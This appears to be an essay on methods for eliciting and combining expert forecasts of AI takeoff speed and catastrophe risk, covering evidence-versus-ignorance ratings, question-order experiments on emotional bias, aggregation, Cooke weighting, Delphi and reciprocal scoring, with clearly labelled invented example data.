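A forecast of 50% can mean that someone has strong evidence on both sides or almost none on either. To distinguish these cases, *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, CSET, 2026) proposes still asking for the probability, but also asking separately how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

Lohn illustrates the difference with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so you can be 1/6 certain of rolling one. Up to four sides could have stars, so the plausibility of rolling one is 4/6. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the probability is 1/3. These numbers differ because you don't know what is on half of the die.

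Lohn represents an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: evidence for, evidence against and ignorance. The probability is the evidence for divided by the total evidence for and against. On this account, the skeptics and the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration could agree on something despite the 250-fold gap between them.

| Group | Evidence for catastrophe | Evidence against | Ignorance | Implied probability |
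|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Concerned group | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |

In this invented example, the groups find the evidence for catastrophe equally weak and disagree only about the evidence against it. Lohn doubts that this describes the real groups. Their stated reasons suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for catastrophe, though nobody had asked them the extra questions.

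The same questions might show where feeling enters a forecast of takeoff speed. Suppose two experts both give a 50% chance of a takeoff within two years. One rates the evidence at 0.45 for, 0.45 against and 0.1 ignorance, and the other rates it at 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9. The second expert has very little evidence behind the 50%, so a change of mood could move it more easily. If frightened experts rated the evidence the same way as calm ones but gave higher probabilities, they would probably be treating ignorance itself as a danger.

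The method has its own problems. Lohn's formula gives an event a probability of 100% if an expert has a trace of evidence for it and none against it, even when the expert is almost totally ignorant. Combining experts' answers is also difficult. Suppose two experts with independent evidence are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. A standard rule gives a combined certainty of 32% if the rest of each answer is ignorance, but about 4% if the rest is evidence against a catastrophe.

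Lohn acknowledges that answers to the new questions could be less accurate than probabilities, because analysts have more practice with probabilities, or more accurate, if people find evidence easier to judge. No one has tested either possibility, or whether the questions reduce emotional bias.

### A sample questionnaire

The questionnaire below combines these methods. It would begin by defining two milestones. AI reaches the first when it can do every research task at a leading AI company at least as well and as cheaply as the company's best researchers. It reaches the second when it is as far ahead of the best human scientists in every field as they are of first-year students. The instructions would ask participants to base their forecasts on evidence and warn them that reviewers with varied views will read their reasons.

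**Speed**

1. Suppose AI has just reached the first milestone.
   - Version A: What is the probability that it reaches the second within 2 years? Within 10? Within 30?
   - Version B: After how many years is there a 10% chance that it has reached the second? A 50% chance? A 90% chance? You may answer "never".
2. How strong is the evidence that this step will take less than two years, and how strong is the evidence that it won't? Rate each from 0 to 100. The two numbers may add up to less than 100, but not more.
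3. After the first milestone, how many months will AI capability take to double? Will each later doubling take more time or less, and by what percentage?
4. How many doublings separate the two milestones?
5. What are your main reasons, and what is the best argument against them?

**Outcome and feeling**

6. What is the probability that advanced AI has an extremely good long-run effect on humanity? An extremely bad one?
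7. When you think about the future of AI, how afraid do you feel, from 0 to 10? How hopeful?

**Today**

8. How is your mood today, and has anything unrelated to AI affected it?

A computer would randomly decide whether each person sees the speed questions or the outcome questions first, and whether they get version A or B. Question 8 comes last for everyone because asking about mood earlier could change mood's influence on the other answers, as asking about the weather did. A researcher who wanted to reduce mood's influence this way could ask question 8 first for a random half of participants.

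Suppose 400 experts take part. About 200 get version A, 100 in each order, and their answers look like this:

| Invented results for version A | Speed first | Outcome first |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of the second milestone within 2 years | 20% | 28% |
| Correlation between that chance and fear | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Average fear, from 0 to 10 | 5.0 | 5.1 |

The order of the questions was random, so the two groups should otherwise differ only by chance. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the standard error of the difference in the first row is 25 × √(2/100), or about 3.5 points. The 95% confidence interval for the eight-point difference therefore runs from about 1 to 15 points. Thinking about outcomes first probably made a fast takeoff seem more likely, though the effect could be very small.

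The correlation between fear and experts' estimates rose from 0.15 to 0.45, a change that would occur by chance only about one time in 50. This suggests that frightened experts raised their estimates more than calm ones, because the correlation would have stayed the same if everyone had raised their estimate by eight points. Comparing correlations could reveal an effect even if the average estimates were equal, since frightened experts might move toward a fast takeoff while hopeful ones moved away from it.

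The third row is a check for the opposite effect, that thinking about speed makes people afraid. Those who answered the speed questions first reported about as much fear as the other group, so answering those questions doesn't seem to have frightened them. Years of thinking about speed could still have frightened both groups before the survey.

An order effect could have causes other than emotion. Someone who has just given catastrophe a 40% chance may raise their estimate of a fast takeoff to make the two answers look consistent, even if they feel nothing. Adding a version that asks about fear but not about the odds of catastrophe would help separate these explanations. An order effect also doesn't show which order gives the better forecast. If there is no order effect, feelings may still matter, because the experts could have been equally afraid before they saw any question.

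### Less than an hour of training

Forecasting methods have the best evidence of improving accuracy in general. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested a training course of less than an hour in four forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a Russian missile test before a given date. A randomly chosen group first learned to check how often similar events had happened before, average independent estimates, revise forecasts in proportion to new evidence and recognize common biases. The training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11%, which would turn a score of 0.20 into one between about 0.18 and 0.19.

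The test measured accuracy, and the gain could have come without any change in the influence of emotion. The advice to check past cases is also harder to follow for takeoff, because there are no past takeoffs to check. Training can teach people to look for comparisons, but it can't settle whether the better comparison is the slow pace of most historical change or the arrival of humans.

Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that training, teamwork and grouping the best forecasters together all improved two aspects of accuracy in these tournaments, calibration and resolution. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. Resolution is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

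Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) then used a statistical model to work out why. Their model separates bias, which pushes forecasts in one direction, from noise, which scatters them at random, and from differences in how much useful information forecasters have. All three methods reduced noise. The blog Commoncog quotes Satopää as saying that the methods were meant to reduce bias, but only teamwork did so.

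### What averaging can't remove

Averaging a panel's forecasts partly cancels out the effects of mood when some experts are gloomy and others cheerful, because those effects are noise. But if most of the panel dreads AI and this shifts their forecasts in the same direction, the average will be biased.

Suppose each expert's estimate equals the correct answer plus a shared bias b and a personal error. The personal errors average zero, have a standard deviation of s, and are independent of one another. Averaging n experts leaves b unchanged but divides the variance of the personal errors by n, so the expected squared error of the average is

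b² + s²/n.

Take a shared bias of 0.10, or ten percentage points on a probability, and an individual spread of 0.20.

| Number of experts | Squared error from bias | From individual differences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| 25 | 0.01 | 0.0016 | 0.0116 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.0104 |
| No limit | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

The first 24 additional experts remove more than three quarters of the error. The next 75 remove almost none, and no number of experts can bring the error below 0.01. Halving the shared bias to b = 0.05 would reduce the error much more. Five experts would then have an expected squared error of 0.0105, and a panel with the original bias would need 80 experts to match that.

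*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, similarly found that simple averaging improved real tournament forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. More complex methods, such as prediction markets, also reduced bias and made better use of what different forecasters knew. But a prediction market pays traders according to what happens, and few would wait decades to learn how long a takeoff lasted.

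The choice of experts can reduce the bias in a panel's average. If 15 members of a 25-person panel had a bias of +0.10 and the other 10 had a bias of −0.10, the average bias would be only 0.02, and the expected squared error of the panel's average would fall from 0.0116 to 0.002. A panel recruited from one social circle is unlikely to have such a balance. Mixing AI safety researchers, economists, company engineers and superforecasters makes it more likely, although nobody can measure the biases in advance and they may still point the same way.

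### Weighting experts by their past performance

Averaging forecasts gives careful and careless forecasters equal weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician and risk analyst, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. Analysts have used it for subjects such as nuclear safety and volcanic eruptions.

For each question, an expert gives three numbers: a low one that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Some of the questions are test questions whose answers only the analyst knows. If the expert is well calibrated, then out of 20 test questions, the true value should fall below the low number about once, between the low and middle numbers about nine times, between the middle and high numbers about nine times, and above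 the high number about once.

Suppose the test questions ask how many months AI took to reach various past milestones. One expert's results are six, ten, four and zero, so the milestones' true waits were often shorter than even the expert's lowest number. To score this, the analyst compares the observed share in each range, sᵢ, with the expected share, pᵢ:

2 × 20 × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ) ≈ 17.1.

A well-calibrated expert would produce a score this high less than one time in a thousand, so this expert would get almost no weight. The method also rewards narrow ranges, because otherwise an expert could play it safe by answering "between one month and a century" every time.

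Studies of the method have generally found that weighted forecasts are more accurate than simple averages on questions not used to set the weights, though statisticians disagree about how large and reliable the advantage is. These studies measure overall accuracy, not emotional bias. If fear led an expert to consistently predict AI progress too early, the expert's answers to the test questions could reveal the error without anyone asking about fear. But the answers would not reveal a fear that affects only forecasts of what happens after human-level AI, because no test question about that period has a known answer.

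### Discussion with private answers

Experts who talk to each other can share information and correct misunderstandings, but they can also copy the most confident person or make each other more emotional. In experiments on punitive damages, people outraged by a case became more outraged after discussing it, and groups often awarded much more money than their typical member had proposed beforehand.

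The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed early in the Cold War, avoids face-to-face argument. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again, usually over two or more rounds. Nobody knows which answer came from a famous professor. A frightened expert can't alarm the others by tone of voice, although a vivid written argument might still alarm them.

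The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) allows more conversation. Experts investigate the question and answer privately, then see each other's answers and discuss why they differ. They then give a second private estimate, and the organizer averages the second estimates. The group does not have to agree, so members have less reason to give in to pressure. For a quantity such as the length of takeoff, experts first give the lowest and highest plausible values, then a best guess, and finally how confident they are that the range contains the truth. Starting with the extremes makes it harder to settle on one figure too soon.

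Both methods have improved accuracy in some tests on questions whose answers were known or later became known, but I can't assume they also reduce emotional bias. The adversarial collaboration on AI risk hardly changed anyone's mind, so discussion may be better at explaining disagreements than reducing them. If all the panelists start with the same fear, a round of anonymous feedback could even strengthen it by showing them that the others agree.

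### Scoring questions that resolve too late

Forecasters learn from quick feedback, which long-range questions can't provide. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes reciprocal scoring as a substitute. Organizers randomly divide proven forecasters into separate teams, and each team predicts another team's median answer. The organizers can then score everyone within days, even on a question about 2100.

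If the other team's median chance of a takeoff within two years is 12%, someone who predicted 15% has a squared error of 0.0009, and someone who predicted 30% has one of 0.0324. If the teams can't communicate and everyone expects the others to study the question carefully, the best strategy is to work out what a thoughtful person would conclude from the evidence. The rules have to prevent teams from agreeing on a number in advance or settling on an obvious one such as 50%.

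Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting the other team's median, which discourages them from letting an unusual feeling shift their answers. It can't correct a feeling that both teams share. If dread has raised every estimate by ten points, the most accurate prediction of the other team's median will include those ten points, and a calm forecaster who noticed the bias and corrected for it would score worse.

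Karger and colleagues accept that predicting other people's opinions is a poorer test than predicting events. They would trust the method only where it reduces noise or bias, or helps predict outcomes that can be checked. They report that reciprocal scores and ordinary accuracy are highly correlated, at least in the short run, and recommend using both. They also suggest asking about early signs of a long-run outcome, choosing signs closely related to it but not to each other, so that each adds new information.

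For takeoff speed, such signs might include how much work AI agents finish without help, how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed task falls, and whether each gain in AI capability takes less research than the last. A frightened forecaster and a calm one could record predictions for each now and begin comparing them with the results next year.

Karger and colleagues also want forecasters to practice in simulated worlds, estimating probabilities below 1% and learning to distinguish stable systems from ones whose feedback could run out of control. An organizer could run a simulated takeoff hundreds of times in an afternoon, with r above 1 in some runs and below 1 in others, and tell forecasters after each run how long it lasted. Describing some runs as a spreading disease and others as a harmless game would show whether a frightening story changes their estimates when the numbers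 are the same.
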